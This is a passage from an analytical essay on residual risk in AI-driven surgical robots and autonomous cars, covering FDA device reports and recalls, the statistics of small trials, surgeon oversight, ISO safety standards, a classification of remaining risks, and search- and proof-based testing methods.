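The sharp rise in reports is not proof that the AI caused the injuries. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, and if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the risk per operation would not have changed. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report, as the 2013 figures for surgical robots suggest. Each report is evidence only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and surgeons can injure an artery in the sinuses without using a navigation system.

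It is also unclear how the learned software would have caused most of the reported injuries. According to Acclarent, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Most of the reported injuries involved the position of the instrument, which a navigation system determines by tracking the instrument and aligning the patient's scan with the patient's head. A tracking error or poor alignment could make the instrument appear in the wrong place on the screen even if the learned software worked perfectly. The new software could still have disrupted older functions, for example by delaying a display update, but neither the reports nor the published allegations establish that it did.

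Investigators could answer the question with data that the manufacturer and hospitals may hold. They would need the number of operations performed with each software version, and recordings of the displayed positions to compare with scans or video. They could also run the old and new versions on the same recorded operations and measure where their outputs differ.

It therefore remains unconfirmed that a learned component in TruDi failed in a way its tests missed. The case is more useful as evidence about monitoring. After four years and at least 100 reports about TruDi, the public still can't tell whether the AI was involved, whereas Waymo's engineers traced the school bus problem to a particular software release within weeks.

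### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are better evidence than injury reports because someone has confirmed that the product had a problem. An August 2025 letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined recalls of AI devices of every kind, most of them not surgical. According to Reuters' summary, 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

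The letter also pointed to gaps in clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or their data. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap for surgical robots, with clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 cleared robots. The more autonomous robots had such data more often. Lee and colleagues found it for all three robots at level 3 and three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1.

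Early recalls fit the claim that devices can pass their tests with undiscovered problems. But a problem that users find within a year is probably not very rare, so a clinical study of moderate size might have revealed many of these problems. They are more like Waymo's failures in construction zones than its collision with a backwards-towed pickup truck. Software makers may also find and announce problems sooner than makers of other devices, which would raise the share of early recalls even if their products were no worse. The 60 recalled devices are also a small minority, since Reuters counts at least 1,357 AI devices that the FDA has authorised.

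### Eight gallbladders

SRT-H, the research robot with one learned policy for instructions and another for movements, does much more on its own than any of these tools. Kim and colleagues trained both policies on about 17 hours of recordings from pig gallbladders, including recoveries from mistakes. The robot grips, clips and cuts the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. It completed all 17 steps of this task without help on each of eight new gallbladders.

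This is an impressive result for a learned policy that handles soft tissue, which deforms whenever the robot touches it, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Eight operations without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 31 percent (the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31).

Counting steps instead of operations does not lower the upper bound on an operation's failure rate if the steps are independent. Eight operations of 17 steps make 136 successes, for which the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.2 percent per step. But a patient needs all 17 steps to succeed. At that failure rate, the chance of this is (1 − 0.022)¹⁷, or about 69 percent, so the upper bound for the whole operation is still 31 percent.

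The figure of 2.2 percent also averages over very different actions. The robot was tested only eight times on each step, such as the first cut. Suppose one step fails 30 percent of the time and the others never fail. The average failure rate per step would be below 2 percent, but the robot would still have a 6 percent chance of completing all eight gallbladders without a failure.

The steps are also not independent, because all 17 in one operation share the same anatomy and lighting. An unusually short duct could make it harder to grip, clip and cut, so one difficult gallbladder might cause several failures, and an easy one might produce 17 successes. Because the robot can correct itself, a step that begins badly may still count as a success. Self-correction is a strength, but a count of completed steps doesn't show how often the robot needed it.

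The number of operations needed depends on the standard. To show that serious failures are no more common than the injuries and deaths in the FDA reports (83 per 100,000), the robot would need to complete about 3,600 operations without a serious failure. If the standard is the 2 percent complication rate from the earlier studies, it would need to complete 150, which a research group could probably manage on animal organs.

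### What the test left out

More operations of the same kind would narrow the bound only for the conditions of the test. Organs outside the body don't bleed when cut, and they don't move with breathing. The pigs' gallbladders had none of the inflammation and scar tissue found in many human patients. The experiment also covered only clipping and cutting. In a real operation, the surgeon must first free the duct and the artery from the surrounding tissue, and a mistake at that stage can lead to clipping and cutting the wrong duct.

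Another 2026 experiment, reported in *SurgVIL*, suggests how much such differences can matter. Researchers trained several policies to perform a needle task and ran each 20 times on three kinds of material. ACT is an established method for learning from demonstrations.

| Policy and training | Suture pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken breast with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, 500 examples of one kind | 17 | 1 | 1 |
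| ACT, 1,000 examples of that kind | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| ACT, 500 of that kind and 500 of a second kind | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| Best policy tested | 19 | 14 | 9 |

A tester who used only the suture pad would have rated the second policy highest among the three ACT versions, although it was nearly useless on tissue. Doubling the same kind of data didn't help. The second kind of data, apparently from surgical videos, helped a lot, but even the best policy failed more than half the time on chicken breast with fake blood. These results show that success on one material is a poor guide to success on another. They are not grounds for predicting that SRT-H would fail in a living patient, because it trained and succeeded on real gallbladders.

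### Live animals and patients

Researchers have since run tests in living animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a policy for removing an appendix with two instruments, trained on demonstrations by people using instruments by hand rather than on recordings of a robot. The policy completed the operation in three of four live rabbits under shared autonomy, in which a person keeps part of the control.

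A living rabbit bleeds and breathes, so the experiment fills some of the gaps SRT-H left. But with one failure in four trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 75 percent. The result also reflects the policy and the person working together, so it doesn't show how the policy would perform alone.

There is almost no evidence on autonomous surgical AI in patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, reports no clinical investigations of it in humans. As described above, robots do cut bone and hair follicles in patients without anyone holding the tool, but a machine that mills a registered bone to an approved plan differs greatly from a policy that decides where to put a clip on a duct.

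### Can the surgeon step in?

A surgeon is present at each of these operations and can stop the machine. If surgeons reliably caught its errors, an undiscovered failure mode would delay the operation but harm nobody. Makers and regulators already rely on surgeons to do this. Lee and colleagues note that robots at levels 2 and 3 limit risk by having the surgeon review and choose what the robot will do.

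The old FDA reports give this argument some support. When surgeon-controlled robots stopped with a system error, teams abandoned the robotic procedure and continued by other means in 330 of 536 cases, and restarted the system in 231, with some doing both. Twenty-three of the reports were filed as injuries and one as a death. But in these cases the system error alerted the team to the problem. If a learned policy mistook the bile duct for the cystic duct, it would continue operating, and the surgeon would have to notice the mistake without an alarm.

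The surgeon may also have too little time to intervene. Suppose an instrument moves at 20 millimetres a second and an artery lies five millimetres from its tip. The tip reaches the artery in a quarter of a second, which is faster than most people can see a problem and press a pedal. Agler includes among the risks of autonomous devices that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues make the same point about guidance software in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft white paper for a society of surgeons. A surgeon cannot undo a cut through the bile duct, whereas a doctor can often check a wrong diagnosis before acting on it.

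Engineers can give surgeons much more time to react. If the robot moved at five millimetres a second, the surgeon in the example would have a full second. Better still, the robot could pause before every irreversible action and wait for approval. This suits gallbladder removal well because only a few of its steps are irreversible. The surgeon could still make the wrong decision during a pause.

Surgeons' skill is harder to protect, because if robots took over routine operations, surgeons would get less practice and would be left with the hard cases. A surgeon who takes over in the middle of a problem needs to understand immediately what the robot has done and then do the difficult part by hand. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that inadequate experience with emergencies contributed to some of the serious incidents, even among surgeons who were operating the robot themselves throughout.

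Agler warns that clinicians may defer to a machine even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or may reject good advice. Trust is a particular problem with guidance tools. Surgeons use navigation systems because the instrument is out of direct sight, so they are least able to check the display when it matters most. The first TruDi lawsuit alleges a situation of this kind. A surgeon's supervision therefore does not provide the independent safeguard that a second sensor working on a different principle might.

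If SRT-H failed as often as the upper bound on its failure rate allows, and every failure could injure the patient, a supervising surgeon would have to catch all but about one in 370 failures to match the injury rate in the FDA reports. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, since the true failure rate may be far lower and many failures, such as a dropped clip, would hurt nobody. But the calculation shows that supervision by a surgeon can't replace a measured failure rate, because the share of failures the surgeon must catch depends on that rate.

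Testers can also measure the catch rate. In a simulator, they could shift the displayed position of an instrument by a few millimetres, or make the robot reach for the wrong duct, and count how many surgeons notice in time. Agler names human factors testing as one way to reduce the risks of autonomy, but testers can only stage errors they have thought of.

### How the FDA is responding

The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows, usually without clinical tests, that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the predicate). This avoids much repeated work when a new model differs little from an old one. But small differences add up over many generations, so a device can end up very different from the one originally examined for safety. Lee and colleagues call this "predicate creep" and report that others have already identified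 it in surgical robotics.

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit before sale. Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the 50-page document covers stability and delays, the control of instrument position and motion, the surgeon's view, software, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data and training, among other things. Most of these topics correspond to failures in the older reports, such as unintended movements and lost video. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that surgical robots are also among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

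RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups asked the agency to limit the draft guidance's cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation. Simulation matters for finding rare failures because it is the only affordable way to run thousands of operations, but a simulator without realistic bleeding or scar tissue leaves out the same conditions that bench tests do.

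The FDA set aside a separate event for autonomy, a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. The announcement, the FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to discuss the benefits and risks of robots that act autonomously or that surgeons control from a distance. Its stated goal was to deepen the agency's understanding, which suggests that firm requirements for autonomous robots are still some way off. (A discussion paper that the FDA (2026) issued in August deals with generative AI in medical devices.)

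Guzman and colleagues propose three tiers of risk, and would require rigorous randomised trials for the highest, which includes any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself. They also want makers to watch for performance drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change. For software updates, they favour plans in which the FDA approves specified changes in advance, together with the tests each update must pass. The boundaries between the tiers need work, though, because surgeons steer two of the top-tier examples, the MIRA and Versius robots.

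The FDA already has a stricter route, premarket approval, for devices in its highest risk class. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Yang (2017), in *Medical robotics*, expected that some future robots might fall into this class, and Agler now tells developers that adding autonomy to a moderate-risk device may move it there. Lee and colleagues warn that approval takes more time and money, which is harder on small companies than large ones, and that specialties with few patients could wait longest for new robots. A trial large enough to reveal a failure that occurs in one operation out of 1,000 would need about 3,000 patients, and finding them might take many years if the operation is rare.

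## What kinds of residual risk remain

Residual risk has nearly the same definition in medicine and in the car industry. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, defines it as the risk that remains after the maker has put its risk controls in place (ISO, 2019). FAME's *Residual risk* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the ISO 26262 definition as "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". ISO 21448 adopts the vocabulary of ISO 26262 and adds no separate definition (ISO, 2022). All three standards treat risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm.

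Safety standards differ in the causes of risk they cover. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, ISO 21448 with functional insufficiencies, and ISO/SAE 21434 with cyberattacks on cars. ISO 14971 covers medical device risks in general, including data security. ISO 21448 also excludes functions that already have well-trusted tests, such as airbags, and its introduction singles out functions that use machine learning. It evidently treats conventional validation as much better suited to some parts of a car than to others.

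Makers also have to consider risks together. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains that several small risks, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. If a surgical robot has 50 accepted risks that each injure one patient in 10,000, together they injure about one in 200. But this total includes only the hazards the maker has identified. An unidentified hazard that injures one patient in 100 would make the real residual risk three times the calculated one.

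### Known and unknown scenarios

A scenario in ISO 21448 is a sequence of scenes on the road, such as a cyclist swerving around a parked van. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, the standard sorts scenarios by whether anyone knows of them and whether they make the car behave hazardously. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the standard's name for its subject.)

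| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian at a crossing, for whom the car reliably stops | A road sign that the car is known to mistake for a vehicle, so that it brakes |
| **Unknown** | An odd-looking lorry that nobody tested and the car handles well | The backwards-towed pickup in Phoenix, before the first Waymo hit it |

A scenario's place in the table depends on the car as well as the road. A repair can make a hazardous scenario harmless, and a bad update can make it hazardous again.

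Makers have to evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly and need statistical tests for unknown ones, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, describes the search for unknown hazardous scenarios. When testers find one, they add it to the known ones, and engineers can modify the system and test it again. They may repeat this until they judge the estimated residual risk acceptable, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes.

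Each round of validation can shrink the group of unknown hazardous scenarios, but no number of rounds can show that the group is empty, because a system with a low failure rate can run for a long time without failing. A car that meets an unknown hazardous scenario on average once every billion miles would have about a 90 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without meeting one.

ISO 21448 asks makers to show only that the likelihood of meeting a hazardous scenario is sufficiently small. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* points out that the standard provides no way to measure the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Engineers can use the Good-Turing method to estimate the combined probability of the scenarios they have not seen, if they group failures consistently.

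*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises the more basic objection that the standard assumes developers can write complete enough specifications before release. The standard's 2022 edition partly addresses this with a new clause requiring makers to monitor their cars after release, and Betschinske and colleagues mention checking whether the original estimate of residual risk was accurate. But makers still have to make the release decision before they have that evidence.

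### Chance and lack of knowledge

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. Risk, in their definition, is the expected loss when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about those probabilities, knowledge that could be gained in principle but perhaps not in practice. Only outcomes that are severe enough count as harm, so a car that misidentifies the colour of a parked van has made an error but hasn't created a safety problem.

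Suppose engineers know from long experience that one surgical robot injures one patient in 1,000. They are 99 percent sure that a second robot never injures anyone, but there is a 1 percent chance that it has a defect that injures one patient in ten. The next patient faces the same risk from either robot, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. Over 1,000 operations, the first robot would injure about one person. The second would probably injure nobody, but if it has the defect, it would injure about 100.

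Suppose each robot completes 30 trial operations without an injury. The first robot's risk is still one in 1,000, because the trials add almost nothing to what engineers already knew. If the second robot were defective, it would have had only a 4 percent chance of passing, so its estimated risk falls to about one in 23,000. Engineers can learn more about a robot by testing it, but they can reduce a known chance of injury only by changing the robot or how surgeons use it.

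The example generously assumes that the second robot's engineers had good grounds for the 99 percent. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish uncertainty from probability, although some decision theorists think that people can express all uncertainty as probabilities. The distinction seems sensible for undiscovered failure modes, because engineers have little basis for assigning a probability to a failure that nobody has described.

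### One scenario and a whole fleet

A car can be very dangerous in one situation and safe on average. Betschinske and colleagues call the risk in a single scene or scenario microscopic, and the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents, macroscopic. He and colleagues define residual risk as an average of the second kind. In simplified form, it is

residual risk = sum over all scenarios *x* of *P*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

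where *P*(*x*) is how often scenario *x* occurs and *f*(*x*) is the risk in that scenario.

Suppose a car fails every time it meets a particular kind of towed vehicle, which happens once in 10 million miles. It also fails at one in 10,000 ordinary junctions, and it passes one junction a mile. The car is 10,000 times as likely to fail when it meets the towed vehicle as when it passes a junction, but the junctions cause 1,000 times as many failures overall. A developer who wants to lower the average failure rate should therefore work on the junctions first, although someone standing next to the towed vehicle has more reason to care about the rarer failure.

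He and colleagues propose proving that the average stays below a threshold, and they accept that the system may then fail in certain rare cases. Bagchi and colleagues describe a similar shift in networked medical devices, where the goal changes from a good outcome for each patient to a good average outcome for the community.

Averages also predict poorly what will happen in a small number of cases. If a robot injures one patient in 1,000 on average, but one of a hospital's first 20 patients is injured, the injury rate among those 20 is 5 percent.

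It is difficult to calculate the average from scenario tests. *CUBICS* (2026) cites a survey by Lu and colleagues, which found that many methods evaluate risk scenario by scenario but do not handle unknown scenarios, changing patterns of use or combinations of different kinds of evidence well. The average in the formula depends on both *f*(*x*) and *P*(*x*). Testers can measure *f*(*x*) on a track, but they need a new *P*(*x*) if traffic changes, and they have neither value for an unknown scenario.

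### Eight kinds of remaining risk

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025) classifies disturbances by their origin, the layer of the machine where they appear, and whether they affect values, timing or the match between the software's model and the physical machine. This classification is useful for choosing defences, but sorting risks by why they remain after testing is more useful for judging validation.

| Kind | How it leads to harm | Tests that miss it | Example |
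|---|---|---|---|
| Known and accepted | The maker judges a failure rare or mild enough | None; the maker releases the product knowing the result | Emergency braking that very occasionally reacts to a road sign |
| Known but underestimated | The hazard is more common, or the response worse, than the maker thought | Scenario tests that are too few or too easy | Waymo's cars on flooded roads |
| Unseen conditions | The machine meets something absent from its data and tests | Held-out accuracy and fixed scenario lists | The backwards-towed pickup in Phoenix |
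| Unsafe interactions | Parts that work as designed combine badly | Component tests | The Cruise dragging |
| Over-reliance by supervisors | A person trusts the machine and steps in too late | Tests of the machine alone or with an alert supervisor | The distracted operator in Tempe |
| Deliberate attack | Someone looks for a weakness and exploits it | Random fault injection and ordinary driving | A sound that makes a drone unstable |
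| Change after release | The machine or its surroundings no longer match what testers examined | All tests on the earlier version or on a new machine | Waymo's August 2025 update and school buses |
| Faults shared by a fleet | Many copies fail in the same way at once | Tests of one machine; calculations that assume independent failures | Five Waymo cars entering Phoenix roadworks on one day |

ISO 21448 covers several of these kinds under other names. It treats over-reliance as a form of misuse and notes that misuse can result from overconfidence. One of its examples is a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free system steers on the highway. It also uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness in one part that causes harm only in combination with weaknesses in others.

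Attacks differ from the other residual risks because an attacker chooses the situation. Suppose a detector misses a stop sign only when stickers cover it in one pattern. The pattern might appear by chance once in a trillion miles, which would add almost nothing to the fleet's average risk. But an attacker who discovers it can put it on every stop sign in a town. A low failure rate in ordinary traffic is very weak evidence of safety against attack.

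An attacker can also interfere with a system's sensors without breaking into its software. Bulusu describes an attack called RockDrone, in which a single tone makes parts of a drone's gyroscope resonate. The gyroscope then registers rotation that isn't happening, and the drone becomes unstable as it corrects for it. Other attacks can send false satellite positions or make a car's lidar detect obstacles that aren't there. Some attackers design their interference to resemble normal sensor noise, which makes it harder for a statistical monitor to detect.

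After release, sensors can gradually drift, motors can lose torque and valves can start to stick. If a car's camera slowly turns by one degree but otherwise works perfectly, the car will place a pedestrian 40 metres away about 70 centimetres to one side of their true position. That could be enough to confuse the road with the pavement. Bulusu says such mismatches often go undetected before release because laboratories test under nominal conditions.

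### Cases that fit several kinds

Most real failures fit more than one row of the table. Waymo's school bus problem was a change after release because it began with a software update, but it was also an unsafe interaction because the update caused harm by conflicting with an older feature. The later case in Austin, where a remote agent wrongly told the car that there was no school bus with active signals, fits the table poorly because the table covers people relying too much on the car, and here the car relied on a person. It fits best as an unsafe interaction, if the agent counts as part of the system. ISO 21448 supports that reading because its scope includes remote assistance.

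Whether a scenario counts as known can also depend on how precisely it is described. Waymo knew about "a stopped school bus" but not "a stopped school bus that the new prediction software treats the car as obstructing". ISO 21448 doesn't specify how detailed the description should be, and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds ambiguities in the standard's use of "scenario", "hazardous behavior" and "hazardous event". A manufacturer could make its list of unknown scenarios look shorter by describing the known ones more broadly.

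Risks also change category over time. After the first Waymo cars drove into construction zones, the company knew about the failure but overestimated how well its corrections worked, so the risk became known but underestimated. An accepted risk becomes underestimated when field data show that it is more common than the developer believed. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) says that the developer must then re-evaluate and update the system.

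Shared faults are the most doubtful entry in the table because they are not a separate cause. Any failure in the table could affect a whole fleet. They still deserve their own row because averages conceal them. Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,000 malfunctions on one day in 4,000. If the cars malfunction independently, the fleet has about one incident a day, and a 100-day trial will produce about 100. If one condition makes all 4,000 cars malfunction on the same day, the average rate is the same, but the trial has a 97.5 percent chance of finding nothing.

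ISO 26262 defines a related concept, common cause failure, as the failure of two or more elements of one item (ISO, 2018), such as two temperature sensors in the same system, so the term doesn't describe five cars making the same mistake.

### A surgical robot with a new camera

A new example can test whether the classification is useful. Suppose a hospital replaces the worn camera on a surgical robot with a newer model, and the robot begins to misjudge tissue. The robot calculates the distance to the tissue from two views:

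distance = *f* × *B* ÷ *d*

Here *f* is the focal length, *B* is the gap between the two lenses and *d* is how far a point shifts between the two images. The new camera has a focal length 5 percent shorter, but the software still uses the old value. Tissue that is 60 millimetres away now appears to be about 63 millimetres away, so the instrument goes three millimetres too deep.

The failure is an unsafe interaction as well as a change after release, because the new camera would pass its own test and the robot passed its tests with the old camera. If a hospital group replaced all its cameras in the same month, the failure would also be a shared fault. A surgeon who had come to trust the robot might notice the contact too late. Deliberate attack is the only kind of risk that clearly does not apply here.

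The classification is therefore more useful as a checklist, since it can't put each failure into exactly one category. One simple test for the row on change after release is to point the new camera at a target 60 millimetres away and see whether the robot reports 60. ISO 14971 includes maintenance, repair and product changes in a device's life cycle, so the robot's maker has to consider the risks of replacing the camera.

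But the new camera might also show colours slightly differently, and the robot's learned software might then mistake inflamed tissue for healthy tissue. The distance test would not reveal this. The row on unseen conditions suggests also running the software on images of real tissue taken with the new camera. Replacing the camera can thus create two failures that need different tests, and a team that treated both as a single "camera change" problem might have run only the distance test.

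### Who may accept a risk that nobody can describe?

Both car standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". The definition doesn't specify who decides what these concepts are. ISO 14971 requires the maker of a medical device to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. Others decide whether to use the device on a particular patient, and the standard notes that some of these decisions need a doctor who knows the patient's health or opinion.

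Betschinske and colleagues list the main principles in ISO 21448 that car makers can use to turn "unreasonable" into a number. A maker can reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, match the safety of existing systems, keep the added risk small compared with people's natural risk of death, or show that the product prevents more harm than it causes. The last is called a positive risk balance, and "better than a human driver" is a popular version of it.

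ISO 21448 compares automatic emergency braking with human drivers. If people drive *M* kilometres a year and have *A* rear-end collisions, they average one every *M*/*A* kilometres, and the system should brake needlessly no more often than that. With 100 billion kilometres and 50,000 collisions, for example, it could do so once every two million kilometres. This limit is strict because most needless braking doesn't cause a crash, but it is also lenient because the system can't prevent every rear-end collision that people cause.

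The "better than a human" standard has the major advantage of covering undiscovered failures, because a crash counts whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. Its weakness is that it applies only to total harm. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over a given distance and driverless cars kill 60, but 20 of the 60 are children near school buses, where human drivers would have killed two. The cars meet the standard, but leaving the school bus failure in place would still be unreasonable if engineers could fix it in a week.

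"No unreasonable risk" works well as a standard in that case, but only after someone has found the failure, because before then there is nothing specific to judge. The two standards are therefore most useful together, with the comparison to humans limiting the total risk and the reasonableness test applying to each failure that is found.

The public may also not accept a system just because it is better than a human. He et al. cite a survey in which half the respondents would accept driverless cars with a crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population". If the rate is annual, that allows about 170 crashes a year in a country of 340 million people, compared with roughly 36,600 road deaths in the United States in 2025. Public tolerance of risk is inconsistent, though. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that people tolerate far more deaths from cars than from commercial aircraft.

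Patients can reasonably accept a risk that nobody can describe if they are told a limit on it. They do something similar whenever they agree to a new operation. A patient could be told that a robot has completed eight operations on animal organs without a failure, that its failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent, and that operating on living patients may be harder. BSI explains that makers must disclose significant residual risks so that users can choose another device.

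A pedestrian gets no such document and no choice. ISO 14971 notes that people see a risk differently when it seems involuntary, when its cause is poorly understood or when it falls on a vulnerable group. An undiscovered failure near a school bus meets all three conditions. The maker is badly placed to accept this risk for the children, because it profits while they bear the danger. A regulator answerable to the public is better placed to accept it, provided it sees the evidence behind the limit. It should also ask how many cars could fail at once, since a limit on the average crash rate doesn't restrict how much harm a shared fault could do in a day.

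## What other methods add, and what they still miss

Before accepting an undiscovered risk on the public's behalf, a regulator should ask whether the maker could have discovered more of it. Besides running conventional tests, engineers can use other methods to search for failures, prove that certain failures can't happen, or limit the harm from failures that nobody found before release.

### Searching for failures

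Falsification, the method Yusuf and Gaaloul used to compare controllers, turns a requirement into a score that falls below zero when a simulated system violates it. A program keeps changing the inputs to lower the score. Unlike a pass in a conventional pass-or-fail test, a falling score gives a hint about which inputs to try next.

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres a second (43 kilometres an hour) towards a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead, and it must stop at least one metre short. If it takes *t* seconds to react and then slows by *b* metres a second every second, the score is

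score = 30 − 12*t* − 12²/(2*b*) − 1

| Simulated run | Reaction time *t* (s) | Braking *b* (m/s²) | Stops after (m) | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry road | 1.0 | 6 | 24.0 | +5.0 |
| Daylight, wet road | 1.0 | 5 | 26.4 | +2.6 |
| Dusk, dry road | 1.3 | 6 | 27.6 | +1.4 |
| Dusk, wet road | 1.3 | 5 | 30.0 | −1.0 |

A fixed list of tests with one wet run and one dusk run would record two passes. A search program could use the falling score to try wet roads and dusk together, and would find the run in which the car stops with its bumper touching the pedestrian.

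The choice of search method can strongly affect whether testing finds a violation. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) used a language model to choose the inputs. One requirement was that a simulated car stay at or below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds, with a negative score indicating a violation. Full throttle for only part of that time scored +0.42, and full throttle throughout scored −0.21. Random search found no violation in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. The language model found one on its first attempt every time, because the names "throttle" and "speed" made the answer obvious.

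If a team had treated those 15,000 random simulations as tests, the 3/*n* rule would have given an upper bound of one failure in 5,000 simulations. But anyone could break the requirement by holding the accelerator down. The bound was valid only for randomly chosen pedal positions, which don't resemble the way people drive.

The language model matched or beat the best competing tool on 14 of 21 requirements, but for one requirement about gear changes, it found no violation in ten runs of 100 simulations each. Another tool, FReaK, found a violation in every run, after about nine simulations on average. Gears change in whole steps, so the score stayed flat over wide ranges of inputs and gave the language model little guidance. The language model also never found a violation in a steam condenser run by a learned controller, while FReaK found one every time. A search that finds no failure is therefore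 weak evidence that none exists, unless engineers know how well the search works on similar systems.

Falsification also needs a requirement to violate. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that people have to write these requirements by hand, so the search does not target failures that the specification leaves out.

### Searching for likely failures

On city streets, a search for failures often finds too many. Anthony Corso, a Stanford researcher, says in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) that testers can always find "some pathological situation" that makes a driverless car crash. For example, a pedestrian who sprints into the side of a moving car will be hit whatever the software does.

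Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. As *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) formulates it, the search program chooses a series of disturbances *a* to

maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), subject to *s*ₜ being in *E*

Here *s* is the state of the simulation at each step, *E* is the set of states that count as failures, such as collisions, and *P* is the probability of the whole sequence. The program loses points for each unlikely disturbance and loses far more if the simulation ends without a failure.

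*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles an hour. A search program controlled how pedestrians moved and how much error the sensors had, and it found collisions in all three scenarios. In two of them the pedestrian was to blame, so the collisions didn't show how to improve the car. The third revealed a real flaw in the car, which ignored people until they had stepped off the kerb. The researchers had deliberately used a simple, unsafe set of driving rules, so the experiment shows that the method can find a flaw, but not how well the method would work on a good driving system trained by machine learning.

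In a comparison of two search programs, one trained by reinforcement learning needed about a million simulation steps or fewer in each scenario, while an older tree search needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion.

How probable a failure seems depends on the traffic model. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average keep walking in the same direction, so their program would rate a child who turns back for a dropped toy as unlikely. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) add that the method tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly. When they gave the search program more knowledge about driving, it found a wider variety of failures.

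A variant of adaptive stress testing could help with software updates by searching for situations in which one version of a system fails and another does not. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) demonstrates this search on aircraft collision avoidance. Comparing Waymo's August 2025 release with the previous version in this way might have found the school bus conflict, if the simulator included stopped school buses and a rule against passing them.

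### Proving what a network can't do

Formal verification covers a whole range of inputs at once. Engineers calculate bounds on a network's output over that range, and if the bounds stay within the requirement, no input in the range can make the network violate it.

For example, let *x* describe how near an obstacle is, from 0 to 1. A tiny network calculates a brake command *y*, which must be at least 0.5:

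*h*₁ = max(0, *x* + 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Over the full range, *h*₁ lies between 1 and 2 and *h*₂ between 0 and 1. The lowest possible *y* therefore appears to be 1 − 1 = 0, which is too low to prove the requirement. But this calculation combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂, and no single *x* produces both. If the engineers split the range at 0.5, the lower half gives *y* ≥ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the upper half gives *y* ≥ 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. That completes the proof. (The true value of *y* is always 1.)

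The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 100 inputs would produce about 10³⁰ pieces, and a camera image has far more than 100 inputs. Better tools choose their splits carefully and calculate tighter bounds. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, from a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. They proved several safety properties and found an input for which one network broke a requirement. Networks that interpret street scenes are much larger. According to Stanford HAI's article, proving a complete autonomous vehicle free of failures would take too much computation.

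A proof covers only the conditions engineers specify, however much computing power they have. They can prove that a detector still reports a pedestrian when every pixel in one photograph changes by up to 1 percent, but they can't prove that it recognises every image of a person pushing a bicycle, because they can't define that set of images as pixel ranges. Likewise, a proof about a braking controller assumes a certain grip between tyres and road, so it doesn't apply to ice if the engineers assumed a dry surface.

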